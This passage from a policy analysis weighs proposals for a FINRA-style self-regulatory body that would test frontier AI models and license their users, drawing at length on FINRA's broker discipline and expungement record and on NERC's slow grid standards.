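Smaller developers object to being left out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was over who writes them and who gets to take part. Thomas's design would not satisfy him, because foreign companies would have to obey the rules without votes or board seats. Thomas defends this by comparing it to stock exchanges, where foreign companies list under American rules they had no part in writing, and by arguing that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. Licensed users would be in much the same position as Cohere, with even less money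 for lobbying.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's AI "czar", has the opposite objection. He thinks an SRO would be a government regulator in disguise. In August he called the word "self" a "total fig leaf" and the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article sympathetic to Sacks, quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for tests while China moved ahead.

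The objection about delay is weaker against an SRO than against an agency like the FAA, because the body Thomas proposes could update its tests immediately and would examine perhaps a dozen companies. The objection is more serious for user licensing, because applicants could number in the thousands and Anthropic was already falling behind on its reviews despite its commercial incentive to be quick.

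Sacks also argued, in response to Amodei's November essay, that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but makers of small custom models can't. Thomas's membership threshold would spare most of those makers, because it applies to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a level only a handful of models on the market had reached in July. But a company that adapts an open-weight model would still have to use a registered one and vouch for its changes, so Sacks's objection partly holds for such companies. Safety advocates respond that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

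Other critics think that a private body would be too weak. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators in his plan to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology executives' manifestos, argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The blogger thezvi reported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies had already failed to give evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. That is one commentator's judgment, but it fits the worry that companies will keep voluntary promises only while doing so is easy.

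Thomas argues that members would want their rivals inspected, because any given rule burdens some companies more than others, and that if the SRO still did nothing, the supervisor could act against the offender and punish the SRO. The first point doesn't carry over to users. A developer gains when a competitor's model is delayed, but gains little when one dishonest tester is exposed, and may lose a customer. However, developers can cut off a user's account without the government's help, so a private licensing body would have one real penalty from the start, as long as developers obeyed its decisions.

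Critics also disagree about how much the government should control the body. The Cato Institute wants close public supervision on constitutional grounds, while Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Thomas tries to satisfy both by giving a public agency the final say over the rules while protecting the board's members from dismissal by the president. Close supervision would also give a politically motivated agency more ways to interfere, so he proposes limiting the subjects that the supervisor's edits may cover.

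All these plans except the voluntary ones and California's depend on the federal government. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes legislation more likely, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may be unreceptive. In April Thomas thought an SRO could pass as a bargain that gave opponents of regulation a single national rulebook overriding state laws and gave safety advocates binding rules. By December the two companies most active in the debate disagreed about overriding state laws. OpenAI had asked Congress to do it, while Anthropic's Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. California's scheme for licensing verification organizations could depend on which position prevails.

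## How does FINRA license brokers, and does it keep out bad ones?

Most of the 2026 plans use FINRA's name for a body that would test AI models, but much of FINRA's work is licensing people. It had 639,723 registered brokers at the end of 2025, and 46,795 people had joined the industry during the year, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). FINRA is therefore a closer precedent for vetting AI users than for approving models. It is good at recording which brokers have misbehaved but much worse at removing them from the industry.

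### Who runs FINRA

In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges to police their own members, but dealers also traded many securities outside any exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to this over-the-counter market and led to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. Congress did not generally require brokerage firms to join a self-regulatory body until 1983, according to Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). FINRA had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*.

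Besides approving FINRA's rules, the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them, though Thomas notes that it rarely does so. Member firms fund FINRA. Its budget assumes no income from fines, because a regulator that depended on them would have a reason to look for easy violations. FINRA's board may spend money from fines on only four purposes, which include new technology and investor education, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

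FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James (Randall 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

The public majority grew out of a scandal. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee the Nasdaq market, which it then owned, and that market makers (dealers who quote prices to buy and sell) had undue influence over NASD's regulatory work. This is the clearest case of capture in FINRA's history, because NASD had the authority to act but the firms it regulated influenced how it used it. The settlement imposed 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in NASD's governance.

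In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority among its governors, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a report from the small news site Bureaucracy Times. Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, and governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that selling Nasdaq in 2006 removed the old conflict of interest and that professional staff now decide whom to charge. This is a fair answer to the specific problem of 1996, but brokerage firms still have a strong interest in how FINRA treats their sales practices. Thomas cites FINRA's public majority as a model for an AI body, but that majority may soon end.

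### From job offer to licence

To get a broker's licence, an applicant first needs a job at a FINRA member firm, which has to sponsor him. The firm files Form U4, which covers his past employers and any criminal charges, regulatory actions, customer complaints and bankruptcies. The firm must also look into his character and record, and it submits his fingerprints for an FBI check. The form goes into the Central Registration Depository, a database that FINRA and state regulators use, under a number that stays with him when he changes firms.

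Like Anthropic and OpenAI, FINRA therefore prefers to deal with organizations, but when Egan, Matvos and Seru studied the industry, the smallest of its more than 4,000 firms had a single adviser. A broker who wants to work alone can register his own firm and submit to inspection. Anthropic's rules largely close that option to lone security testers.

The applicant then takes exams. Anyone over 18 may take the introductory one, but applicants need a sponsor for the Series 7, which qualifies them to sell most kinds of securities. Most states also require the Series 63, on state law. These exams test knowledge and reveal little about honesty. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) found that advisers who had passed the Series 65 or 66, which qualify people to give investment advice, were 50 per cent more likely to be disciplined for misconduct than the average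 adviser. This is probably because they work with ordinary households, where most complaints arise.

Federal law also excludes some people outright, which the industry calls statutory disqualification. The Securities Exchange Act disqualifies anyone convicted of a felony in the past ten years and people convicted of certain misdemeanours involving money or securities. It also disqualifies people whom regulators have barred, people under court orders to stay out of the securities business, and people who deliberately lied on their registration forms.

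A disqualified person can return to the industry only if a firm that wants to employ him applies to FINRA and explains how it would supervise him. If FINRA's staff oppose the request, its appeals body, the National Adjudicatory Council, decides. FINRA notifies the SEC of approvals, and the SEC can object. The firm risks its own reputation by hiring him, so it has a reason to watch him. An AI licensing body could let an expelled tester return in a similar way, under the supervision of a named organization.

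### A complaint and its consequences

Once the broker has his licence, anyone can look him up on BrokerCheck, FINRA's free public website. It shows his past jobs, the exams he has passed and any "disclosures", which fall into 23 categories from criminal offences to personal bankruptcy.

Suppose a retired client complains that her broker put her savings into unsuitable investments. His firm must report the complaint, which can appear on his record before anyone has decided whether it is true. If the firm pays her to settle, the settlement goes on his record too. FINRA may also investigate, and its Rule 8210 lets it compel firms and brokers to hand over documents and testify, according to the National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms*. A broker who refuses risks a bar from the industry.

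If FINRA's staff think the evidence supports formal discipline, they tell the broker the proposed charges, and the broker can respond in writing. Many brokers then settle by accepting a penalty without admitting or denying the findings. A broker who contests the charges gets a hearing and can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, then the SEC, then a federal court.

One recent case had reached the third stage of this process by August 2025. FINRA fined Wilson-Davis & Co., a Salt Lake City firm, $490,000. It also fined one of the firm's people, Byron Barkley, $25,000, suspended him from supervisory roles for six months and required him to pass his exams again. The firm and Barkley appealed to the SEC, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025).

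FINRA's heaviest penalty is a bar for an individual and expulsion for a firm. After a 2024 court ruling in a case brought by Alpine Securities, FINRA changed its rules on expulsions that take effect before the SEC reviews them. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025) reports that FINRA barred a representative who had gained unauthorized access to a system holding the account numbers of about 8.2 million customers. The firm took about three months to notice. The representative was licensed, so screening at entry had not prevented the abuse. The firm had to detect it by monitoring its own systems, as an AI developer would have to do with a vetted user.

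### How often FINRA punishes people

The fullest figures are in FINRA's *Key Statistics*, which run to 2024:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Compensation to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
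| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |

In 2024 FINRA barred about three in every 10,000 registered brokers. For 2025 it reported $74.2 million in fines and $3.4 million in surrendered profits, slightly more than the year before.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counts FINRA's published cases, and its totals differ from FINRA's. It found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22 per cent from 552 in 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). It also put all financial penalties at $154 million, up 77 per cent. That total is hard to reconcile with the firm's own count of $75 million in fines and with customer compensation, which fell to about $15 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

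The fall in FINRA's enforcement cases doesn't show by itself whether FINRA is captured by its members. Fewer cases could mean that it has gone soft on them, but Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* offers other explanations. Customers complain less when markets rise, there are fewer firms to punish, and FINRA now prefers to have firms fix minor problems. The number of firms explains little, since it fell by only 2 per cent in 2025. FINRA's cases under the SEC's rule that brokers must act in retail customers' best interest rose to 44, from 38 in 2024 and 21 in 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Reg BI Cases Keep Increasing* (2026).

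Executives at small brokerage firms have said for years that FINRA targets them because they lack the money or influence to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). If they are right, the uneven enforcement could indicate regulatory capture. But small firms might also break more rules, so testing the complaint would require comparing penalties for similar offences.

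### Brokers who offend again

Egan and colleagues used BrokerCheck to build a dataset of every adviser registered between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. They counted an adviser as having a misconduct record if BrokerCheck showed a disclosure in any of six categories, such as a settled customer dispute, a regulator's final action or a dismissal after allegations. They left out pending complaints and complaints the firm had denied.

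About 7 per cent of advisers had such a record, and 0.6 per cent acquired a new disclosure of this kind in a typical year. The first share was about twelve times the second, which would not happen if the industry expelled every offender at once. The typical settlement was $40,000, and a quarter were above $120,000.

Among currently registered advisers with a misconduct record, 38 per cent had at least two disclosures. Egan and colleagues calculated that the figure would be about 6.6 per cent if complaints were spread randomly across advisers. They compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, to account for differences between firms and places. Those with a past offence were still about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. The risk was highest soon after an offence, with about 11 per cent offending again within a year, compared with 1.5 per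 cent in the ninth year.

Firms punished misconduct fairly hard, and almost half of offenders had left their firms by the following year. But 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, at about 10 per cent lower pay and usually at firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. At the brokerage Oppenheimer, almost one adviser in five had such a record, while at Morgan Stanley & Co. fewer than one in a hundred did. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households and in counties with older and less educated residents, so the customers who most needed to use BrokerCheck were probably the least likely to know about it.

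The study's main weakness is its measure of misconduct. A firm may settle a weak complaint because fighting it would cost more, so the measure may count innocent advisers as offenders. But chance complaints would not be so concentrated among the same people. The study also can't show how many dishonest people the background checks kept out, because it covers only people who got in.

FINRA had records on these brokers and authority over them, but it can remove a broker only on limited grounds. A customer settlement goes on a broker's record but does not disqualify him, and FINRA must prove a violation before it can bar him. A lower threshold for removal would protect more customers but end the careers of some innocent brokers. Industry influence may have helped keep the threshold high, but concern for fairness would have the same effect. FINRA later acted against firms that hire many of these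 brokers, and since 2022 it has been able to require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside.

### Complaints that disappear

A broker can ask an arbitrator to erase a customer's complaint, a process called expungement. To grant the request, the arbitrator must find that the complaint is factually impossible, clearly erroneous or false, or that the broker was not involved. The SEC approved this standard on the understanding that erasure would be an "extraordinary remedy", according to FINRA's *Expungement Discussion Paper* (2022).

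In practice, erasing complaints from brokers' records became routine. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, collected 6,660 requests that brokers made between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12 per cent of the misconduct allegations that customers and firms reported. Arbitrators granted 84 per cent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers who had won an erasure were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to face new misconduct allegations, so many of the erased complaints were probably useful warnings.

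Brokers who seek erasure may differ from others in the first place, so Honigsberg and Jacob also estimated the effect of erasure itself. FINRA uses an algorithm to draw a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and some arbitrators are more lenient than others, so two brokers with similar complaints could have different chances of erasure by luck. Honigsberg and Jacob used this randomness to compare brokers whose cases could have gone either way. They found that erasure led to 0.31 more years with new allegations or further erasures and made brokers 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm. Much of the extra misconduct consisted of further successful erasures, so some brokers may have learned mainly how to clean their records.

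Erasure also deletes the complaint from the regulators' own database. FINRA penalizes repeat offenders more heavily, so a broker with an erased complaint may be punished for the next offence as if it were the first. Capture could explain why FINRA's own procedure destroys this information, but the design of the hearings is a simpler explanation, because a customer who has already settled has little reason to come back and argue against the broker's request.

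Brokers also have reasonable grounds to object, because BrokerCheck can carry allegations that nobody has verified. InvestmentNews' *The broker's case for a chance at a clean record* argues that brokers lose out from a flawed process. In March 2026 California's financial regulator posted the case of a broker with more than 22 years' experience who wanted to remove a single $5,000 complaint from over fifteen years before. The customer had settled within two months and was still his client. The regulator listed the request as denied (California DFPI, *Admin. Action Cao Yvan Huu Expungement Order Denied*, 2026). FINRA's rules generally exclude arbitration claims after six years.

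FINRA tightened its rules for erasing complaints in 2023. When a broker brings a separate case just for that purpose, three specially qualified arbitrators must now all agree to the erasure, and state regulators can take part. Honigsberg and Jacob's data end before this change, so the 84 per cent success rate they found may no longer hold.

### Madoff and Stanford

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. FINRA or its predecessor, NASD, examined his brokerage at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. From 1997 they also examined the brokerage's trading every year. But Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to examine.

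Lack of jurisdiction therefore explains much of the failure, but not all of it, because the SEC had authority over the advisory business and also missed the fraud. According to a review published by the SEC (2009), its examiners never got independent trading data to check the trades on Madoff's client statements, and would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious if they had. Madoff's standing as a former chairman of Nasdaq may also have made examiners less suspicious, although that is hard to prove.

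FINRA had less excuse with Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua through a US brokerage that FINRA regulated. The fraud reached $7.2 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra must review its exam process for broker-dealers* (2009). FINRA did not follow up a warning alleging that the bank's assets were worth far less than it owed its clients, according to *Finra Missed Chances to Catch Stanford* (2009), a press report reposted by the Stanford International Victims Group. Its staff did not act on the information because they doubted that an offshore bank's certificates counted as securities, and so whether FINRA had jurisdiction. This looks more like excessive caution than capture.

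FINRA appointed a committee under Charles Bowsher, a former head of the federal government's audit office, to examine both failures. Its *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) urged FINRA to seek wider jurisdiction, make fraud detection central to its examinations and end its "near-total reliance" on data from member firms, according to Investment Executive. Congress has never given FINRA general authority over investment advisers. More than half of FINRA's brokers, 331,802 people, were also registered as investment advisers at the end of 2025, so FINRA oversees only part of their work.

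### Reform or abolition?

FINRA has been revising its enforcement under a programme called FINRA Forward. From March 2026 it offered firms an introductory meeting when it referred a case for enforcement, and in some cases let firms that reported their own violations investigate themselves first (National Law Review, *FINRA Enhancing Enforcement*, 2026). Its chief executive, Robert Cook, also said that FINRA had cut two kinds of request for trading data by 50 and 70 per cent (Mondaq, *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On 'FINRA Forward'*, 2026).

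In June 2026 FINRA published a review by Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, and Paul Eckert, a law professor. Their 24 recommendations include a neutral decision-maker to hear objections to FINRA's demands for documents and a time limit of about five years on investigating some violations. The recommendations would address many of the member firms' longstanding complaints, according to the National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. Some are basic protections that anyone accused of misconduct should want. But together with the request for an industry majority on the board, most of FINRA's recent changes favour the firms it regulates, and customers have gained much less.

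Some critics want to abolish FINRA rather than reform it. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an argument that bodies like FINRA form an "administrative state inside the administrative state", in which private organizations exercise powers that belong to government. On this view, the SEC might as well do the work itself, since it already has to approve FINRA's rules and review its punishments.

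The SEC took a step in that direction in November 2026, when it proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of trading in US stocks and options that FINRA and the exchanges run together. The SEC found that sharing control among 29 owners had made the system difficult to administer, and its chairman noted that costs had grown to nearly $250 million a year, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The SEC would pay its own costs from money appropriated by Congress. The proposal fits the pattern that the Cato Institute calls federalization.

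Hoefer defends the model for its expertise, provided government keeps the final say, and wants Congress to vote again on any compulsory AI body after five years. The Madoff case supports defenders of the model, because a public agency with wider authority did no better than FINRA. But abolitionists mainly object to who may exercise power over people, however well they do it, and the case does not address that objection. Expertise is also a weaker argument for having such a body license individuals, since FINRA's forms, fingerprints and exams require little inside knowledge of the industry.

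### A shared record for AI users

FINRA's database is its most useful feature for AI licensing. Each broker has one number and one file, so any firm that hires him can see what happened at his last firm. AI developers have no equivalent, but they could report expulsions to a shared register and check it before approving anyone.

Sharing the information would not be enough, though. Brokerage firms hired offenders whose records they could see, and the least careful developer might likewise end up with the users the others had expelled. The most serious entries would need to exclude a user from every developer's systems, as a FINRA bar excludes a broker from every member firm, while lesser entries could lead to closer monitoring.

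The register should probably not be public. BrokerCheck is public because customers choose their brokers, but a hacker's victims would gain little from looking him up, since they don't choose him. A public list of people with access to hacking models would also help criminals find accounts worth stealing.

A shared record also spreads mistakes. Several people on OpenAI's forum lost or failed to get access because of identity checks or lapsed plans, and a register that copied those refusals would shut them out everywhere. Honigsberg and Jacob concluded that regulators should rely more on verifying allegations before posting them and less on erasing them afterwards. Verification should be easier for AI than for brokers, because a developer often has a log of what the user asked the model to do, while a dispute over financial advice may depend on a private conversation. A reviewer could examine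 the log and hear the user's explanation before adding an entry. If the entry later proved wrong, the licensing body could hide it from developers but keep a sealed copy, so that it would know about the earlier accusation if the user were accused again.

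## How does NERC make and enforce rules for the power grid?

NERC's rules bind the companies that own and run the high-voltage power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC. Unlike FINRA, which is weakest at removing offenders, NERC is weakest at writing rules on time, because power companies vote on its standards and have sometimes voted down what FERC ordered.

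### From guidelines to law

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the northeastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country ran from $4 billion to $10 billion. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. An hour before the blackout, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. FirstEnergy then lost three major lines because it had not trimmed the trees near them, and its operators did not understand what was happening because its computers were failing.

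NERC already had rules for this situation. A utility that lost a line had 30 minutes to return its system to a safe state, and it had to warn its neighbours of an emergency. FirstEnergy did neither. NERC's investigators found seven violations, three of them by regional coordinators that should have helped FirstEnergy. But NERC was then a voluntary organization that could not fine anyone, and a company that failed an audit had no duty to fix the problem. Some rules were also too vague to enforce. For example, NERC told utilities to keep their lines in working order but had no specific requirements for trimming trees.

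The task force blamed the industry at least as much as NERC for weak standards, because the industry had drafted and voted on them. The first of its 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties (CBS News, 2004). Legislators had drafted bills to do this as early as 1998, but Congress acted only after the blackout, when the Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organization in 2006, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007.

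### How a standard becomes binding

A new standard starts as a written request to a Standards Committee that the industry elects. If the committee accepts the request, a drafting team writes the text. The team's members usually come from the companies that will have to follow the standard. For example, all five members of a 2013 cold-weather team worked for power companies.

NERC then publishes the draft for comment and puts it to a ballot. Voters belong to segments, such as transmission owners, generators and electricity users, and NERC weights the votes so that a segment with many members can't dominate the others. A draft needs two-thirds approval to reach NERC's board of trustees, who must be independent of the companies that NERC regulates. If the board adopts the standard, NERC files it with FERC.

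Under Section 215, FERC can approve a standard only if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard would affect competition. If FERC disapproves a standard, it must send it back to NERC because it cannot edit the text itself. FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter", but NERC writes it.

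Congress probably limited FERC this way because a badly drafted technical rule could cause blackouts, and utilities' engineers know the equipment best. The grid also crosses the Canadian border, and Canadian authorities would be less willing to adopt rules written by a US agency.

The SEC, by contrast, can rewrite FINRA's rules. Thomas wants an AI supervisor to have both powers, partly because he thinks FERC cannot impose consequences when NERC responds inadequately to an order. He overstates FERC's limits, because Section 215 lets FERC take any "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to enforce an order and propose changes to NERC's own procedures. But he is right that FERC can't replace an inadequate standard with one of its own.

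### The members' veto

The vote gave the industry more power than the statute seemed to intend. In March 2010 FERC pointed out that a draft opposed by just over a third of the voters would never reach the board or FERC, even if FERC had ordered NERC to write it. Voters had already blocked one such draft, a revision FERC had ordered to NERC's standard on how companies rate the capacity of their equipment.

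FERC ordered NERC to change the voting process. In September 2010, FERC confirmed the order and rejected the suggestion that NERC could "consider" a directive and then decide not to comply, according to Mondaq's *FERC Confirms That NERC Must Comply With Its Directives Regarding Reliability Standards*. FERC added that it did not want to dictate what the standards contained.

In December 2010, NERC proposed a new Section 321 of its procedures, which lets the board step in if it finds that the usual process has failed to produce a standard that adequately addresses a FERC directive, as Balch & Bingham's *NERC Submits Filing to Revise Rules of Procedure* (2010) explains. FERC approved the change in March 2011 and promised to issue directives "judiciously", according to Mondaq's *One Year Later FERC/NERC Jurisdictional Conflicts Continue to Simmer*. The change created an exception to the industry's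 veto, but only where FERC had issued a directive.

### Metcalf: a standard in 77 days

In April 2013 gunmen fired on transformers at Pacific Gas & Electric's Metcalf substation in California. FERC took no immediate regulatory action. In February 2014 its former chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, described the attack in press interviews, and four senators asked whether the grid was adequately protected, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. On 7 March FERC ordered NERC to file a physical security standard within 90 days.

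NERC shortened its comment and voting periods and filed the standard on 23 May, 77 days after the order. FERC approved it in November in *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014). The process took 19 months from the attack, including 11 months before FERC issued its order.

The standard requires owners of large substations to identify which substations could destabilize the wider grid if attackers disabled them. An outside party must check the list. The owner must then assess the threats to each listed site and write a security plan, which outsiders also review. The owner can reject an outsider's recommendation if it records a technical reason.

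FERC objected to the word "widespread" in the standard. NERC had limited the standard to sites whose loss could cause "widespread instability" but had not defined the word, so a company could read it narrowly to shorten its list of sites. One utility that had helped draft the standard agreed that the word needed interpretation. FERC gave NERC six months to remove or clarify it.

FERC was less firm about who should have the final say over the list. It had proposed letting government authorities add or remove sites, but most commenters, many of them utilities, objected. FERC dropped the idea, saying that it raised substantial policy issues and that audits would be a better use of its resources. Under NERC's *Project 2014-04* (2015), which responds to the order about "widespread", the standard still covers a site only if its owner finds, through technical studies, that losing it would have a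 critical effect on the wider grid.

NERC can therefore write a standard quickly, but the companies kept control of the judgement it depends on. AI rules could have the same weakness. If developers had to restrict access to their dangerous capabilities but each decided which of its own capabilities were dangerous, the strictest vetting would apply only to the capabilities they chose to list.

### Cold weather: ten years without a binding rule

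In February 2011, cold weather in Texas and the Southwest froze instruments and equipment at power plants, and grid operators had to cut off power to customers. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated and concluded that the grid would be more reliable if plant owners were required to prepare for winter, according to NERC's page on the project.

In September 2012 the Standards Committee agreed to consider a rule on cold weather preparedness. The following spring, more than 200 people joined an online briefing on the draft request. Two weeks later, NERC staff told the drafting team that two other NERC committees wanted it to stop. The committees thought the 2011 outages happened because companies had not shared their knowledge and practices, and that a voluntary guideline would deal with this. NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013) records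 that the team recommended dropping the proposal, noting that most of the industry opposed a standard. The Standards Committee dropped it on 5 June 2013.

Voluntary guidelines had already failed in the 2003 blackout. NERC's decision not to require winter protection could be a sign of capture, since the companies that would have paid for it helped persuade NERC. But the committees may have sincerely believed that guidance would be enough, and NERC's rules gave the industry's opinion a great deal of weight. FERC does not appear to have ordered a standard after 2011, so the NERC board had no directive to enforce under Section 321.

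NERC began work on a cold-weather standard again after another freeze in 2018, but had not finished it when a storm struck in February 2021. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said the recommendations made after the 2011 outages "were not acted on".

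A standard adopted in 2013 would probably have helped, because frozen plant equipment was a major cause in both years and the rule would have made owners prepare. It might not have prevented the disaster, though. The proposal would have required only plans, not specific equipment. Frozen gas wells and pipelines also cut off fuel to power plants, and NERC has no authority over gas producers.

Six months after the storm, FERC approved NERC's first binding cold-weather rule, which covered preparedness plans (S&P Global, 2021). In February 2023 FERC approved a separate standard requiring owners to protect their plants against freezing, but ordered NERC to improve it within a year. More than 56 per cent of the weighted industry vote went against the first revision, according to RTO Insider's *Industry Cool on Revised Winter Weather Standard*, and a later ballot also failed. In December 2023 the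 chair of NERC's board, Ken DeFontes, warned that the board would have "no other choice" but to use its special rule if the next vote failed (Utility Dive, 2023). In February 2024 the board approved a standard that the industry had previously rejected.

FERC accepted this version too, and demanded five more changes. According to NERC, the next draft won only 44.54 per cent of the vote, about two points more than on the previous ballot, and this time the board invoked its special power. FERC approved the result in September 2025.

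| Standard | What prompted it | Filed with FERC | FERC approved it | Time from prompt to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Metcalf attack, April 2013 | May 2014 | November 2014 | 19 months |
| Cold-weather plans | Outages, February 2011 | June 2021 | August 2021 | 10½ years |
| Freeze protection, version 1 | Storm, February 2021 | October 2022 | February 2023 | 2 years |
| Freeze protection, version 2 | FERC order, February 2023 | February 2024 | June 2024 | 16 months |
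| Freeze protection, version 3 | FERC order, June 2024 | April 2025 | September 2025 | 15 months |

The current version still exempts a plant owner from adding freeze protection if the cost would force the owner to close the plant early or cancel an unfinished one. The Union of Concerned Scientists (an advocacy group) and a council of regional grid operators told FERC that these tests were subjective. NERC's regional enforcement bodies must now check each claim, and owners must review their exemptions at least every three years. Owners also have up to four years to install new freeze protection, so some plants might not have it until 2029 or later.

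### What made NERC move

NERC moved fastest when FERC named a subject and set a date. FERC had had that power since 2005 but did not use it during the ten-year delay. After Metcalf, FERC issued its order following press coverage and the senators' letter. The 2021 storm made the harm that waiting could cause obvious. A supervisor that acts only after a public disaster will act too late on the risks that matter most, so it may need a duty to respond by a deadline whenever an official investigation recommends a new rule.

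The supervisor also needs a way to bypass the members' vote. Section 321 provided one, though the industry still delayed the cold-weather standards by forcing NERC to hold repeated ballots. The threat of being bypassed gives members some reason to compromise, but in 2025 most preferred to vote no and let the board take responsibility.

Because FERC could not edit drafts, rejecting the first two versions of the freeze-protection standard would have left plant owners with no such rule in the meantime. It approved each one and ordered improvements, which put a weak rule in force quickly and a better one years later. An AI supervisor with the SEC's power to amend rules could fix the text itself, but it would need enough technical staff to do so safely.

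Speed can also produce worse rules. Under the 90-day deadline, NERC sent FERC a security standard that depended on an undefined word. Commissioner John Norris warned at the time against overreacting to Metcalf at the expense of other threats, such as cyberattacks and natural disasters, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs NERC to Propose Mandatory Reliability Standards Regarding Physical Security Risks*.

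### Audits, penalties and appeals

NERC leaves most enforcement to six regional bodies. They audit and spot-check companies and require them to certify their own compliance. Companies also report their own violations, and have a reason to, because section 215 requires any penalty to take into account how promptly the violator tried to fix the problem. Minor violations that the company has fixed often carry no fine.

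A company can settle or ask for a hearing. NERC must then send FERC notice of any penalty, with the record of the case, and the penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after NERC files the notice. The company has 30 days to ask FERC to review the penalty, and FERC can also open a review on its own. A review doesn't suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. A company that loses at FERC can go to a federal appeals court. FERC can also investigate and fine a company directly.

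The law allows fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation, but actual penalties are usually much smaller. The largest appears to be the $25 million that Florida Power & Light agreed to pay in 2009 to settle with FERC and NERC over a 2008 blackout. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against an unnamed company for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards, and news reports identified the company as Duke Energy. Duke's revenue was more than $20 billion a year, so the fine was probably less of a deterrent than the bad publicity and the cost of correcting the violations.

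### Should NERC name violators?

NERC withheld the company's name because FERC's rules keep a case confidential if publishing it would endanger the grid. For years NERC had published notices of cybersecurity penalties without naming the companies. Utilities argued that attackers would know where to look if NERC published the names. Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, answered that customers and state regulators could not hold a utility to account if they didn't know what it had done.

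In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise under which they would publish the violator's name, the standards it had broken and the size of the penalty, but no technical details. Utilities objected, and in September 2020 the staffs decided to withhold the filings entirely, which left the public with less information than it had before the dispute began.

The security argument for secrecy becomes much weaker once the company has fixed the vulnerability. Permanent secrecy also makes lenient enforcement hard to detect, since outsiders can't compare how NERC treats large and small companies. An AI body would face the same security problem if it found that a developer's vetting was easy to fool, because criminals could use an immediate disclosure to choose where to apply. It could delay publication until the developer had fixed the fault.

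### Judging companies and judging people

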